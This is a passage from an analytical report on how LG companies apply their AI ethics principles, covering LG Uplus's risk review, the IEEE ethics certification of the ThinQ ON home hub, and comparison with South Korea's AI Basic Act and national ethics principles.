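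The company's rules on "AI washing", or exaggerating the AI in a product, derive more directly from the principles. A table grades products by how advanced the technology is, from fixed rules to AI agents, and by how far they learn from data and adapt to the user. A washing machine that follows fixed rules should therefore not get the same advertising as one that learns a household's habits. Jeong-Do Management requires this kind of honesty. A committee in each business division reviews the use of the term "AI" from the planning stage. The only result the company reports is that legal review time has fallen from about two weeks to three days. It does not say how many advertisements were corrected or withdrawn.

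### LG Uplus

LG Uplus first selects the AI services that need a review, excluding rule-based statistical models. Staff rate each service's risk as high, medium or low, and use further questionnaires to identify its benefits and its effects on individuals and society. The business department then completes a 40-item checklist, apparently shortened from 98, and supports each yes or no answer with evidence. Testers attack the service with scenarios to look for weaknesses. In a final review, the company approves the service or asks for changes.

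The final review weighs the test results together with "opportunity factors" (benefits). That is normal business practice, but it fits poorly with the ban on violating people's rights, because a reviewer could approve a very useful service that invades someone's privacy. LG Uplus has not published a rule against such approvals.

In the case study, LG Uplus names its AI Ethics Committee as one of the central parts of its stronger governance. The committee is meant to make final decisions on AI ethics, but it was only "Scheduled to Operate" in February 2026. LG Uplus does not explain who makes those decisions in the meantime.

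LG Uplus also obtained certification under ISO/IEC 42001 for all its AI services in June 2025. This international standard covers how a company manages its AI, and certification doesn't establish that a particular chatbot is fair.

### A home hub and its assessor

The LG ThinQ ON is a home hub that responds to spoken requests and controls appliances. In September 2025 it became the first AI product in the world to receive the CertifAIEd ethics mark from IEEE, the engineering body. LG AI Research assessed the hub, which another LG company makes. When LG AI Research qualified as an assessor in September 2024, it said it would prioritize products from LG affiliates.

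The IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA) divides the work between an assessor and a certifier. According to its guide, the assessor selects the criteria, helps the applicant understand them and comments on the evidence. The applicant then writes a "Case for Ethics". The certifier independently reviews that document and related materials before issuing the mark, according to IEEE SA's *Inside the IEEE CertifAIEd™ Assessment Process*. IEEE SA's *LG AI Research’s 2025 Ethical Priorities* confirms that the ThinQ ON went through this review.

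LG therefore could not certify itself. But the certifier depends heavily on a file that the applicant prepared with the assessor's help, so a fault in the hub that both overlooked might not be in the file. IEEE SA's *The Need for IEEE CertifAIEd™* lists Myoung-shin Kim and Soyoung An as lead assessors, and two of the laboratory's ethicists have the same names. LG has not said who assessed the hub.

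The published results are mostly about policies and documents. For accountability, LG AI Research cites an ethics secretariat and a mandatory company policy. For transparency, it cites a user manual that explains what the hub can and can't do. For bias, it cites measures for Korean speakers and "plans" for other regions. Such evidence is too weak to support the laboratory's conclusion that the certificate means ethical risks are "blocked in advance".

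### The other affiliates

LG Chem and LG CNS were founding members of the working group, but the latest Accountability Report has no case studies on them or the other affiliates. The affiliates may have unpublished rules.

In June 2024, Kim Yu-chul signed a company letter answering questions from US Senator Mark Warner about deceptive AI in elections. In it, LG AI Research (2024) commits itself to "clearly indicating when outputs are generated by AI" and gives the example of LG Household & Health Care packaging that carries the words "inspired by EXAONE Atelier". EXAONE Atelier is the laboratory's image generator, but a shopper who has never heard of it would not learn from these words that AI had helped design the packaging.

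According to the letter, the laboratory at the time offered its generative models for industrial use only to affiliates and selected partners, and gave business customers terms or guidelines on proper use. This gave the laboratory a form of influence that the working group lacks, because an affiliate that wanted the models had to deal with the laboratory. That influence would not extend to AI that an affiliate built itself or bought elsewhere.

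### The voluntary scheme and the law

LG's principles are voluntary, but since January 2026 its companies have also had to follow South Korea's AI Basic Act. In August 2026, the government ministries concerned (관계부처 합동) jointly published *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙*, a set of national ethics principles under Article 27 of the Act that are not legally binding. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister at their launch, had led LG AI Research when it published LG's principles exactly four years earlier.

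The government has seven principles: human-centredness, privacy, fairness and inclusiveness, accountability, safety, reliability and transparency. Five of them closely resemble LG's, and reliability overlaps with LG's promise that its AI will work robustly. LG has no separate principle for privacy, but the laboratory checks for it in practice.

The two texts differ most on accountability. The government asks companies to establish who is responsible when something goes wrong and to ensure victims get effective redress, with a procedure for requesting it quickly. LG's accountability principle covers roles and responsibilities before anything goes wrong. The government's text would therefore be more helpful to a customer whose urgent repair came too late, although the customer would have no right to enforce it. Neither text ranks its principles in case they conflict.

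Experts found the national principles too weak. In *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity*, Lee Gyu-lee (2026) quoted Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University as saying "there are no sanctions for not following them". Choi wanted industries and companies to write more concrete codes for individual services. An unnamed industry official said companies had to do these things anyway.

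The criticism about detail applies to the wording of LG's five principles but much less to the rules LG uses to apply them. LG Electronics' marketing grades and LG Uplus's checklist are the sort of company rules Choi asked for. The criticism about force applies more widely, because LG has published no penalty for breaking a principle and no case in which it stopped a product for breaking one. Still, LG can discipline its staff as their employer, a power that a non-binding government text doesn't provide, and the laboratory can hold up a project whose assessment is unfinished.

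Six months before this debate, Lee Hong-rak, co-head of LG AI Research, said that LG wanted to "proactively establish the safety and trustworthiness of technology" instead of responding passively to changing rules such as the AI Basic Act (*LG AI Research Releases Ethics Accountability Report*, The Asia Business Daily, 2026).

The dates partly support Lee, because the laboratory began assessing all its projects two years before the Act took effect. The laboratory's plans for 2026, however, closely follow the Korean and European acts. It will keep rigorous assessments for projects with high risk or impact and simplify them for the rest. This responds to researchers' complaints about the burden and focuses effort where harm is most likely. Some low-risk projects will therefore get a lighter check under the new law than they did when the scheme was purely voluntary.
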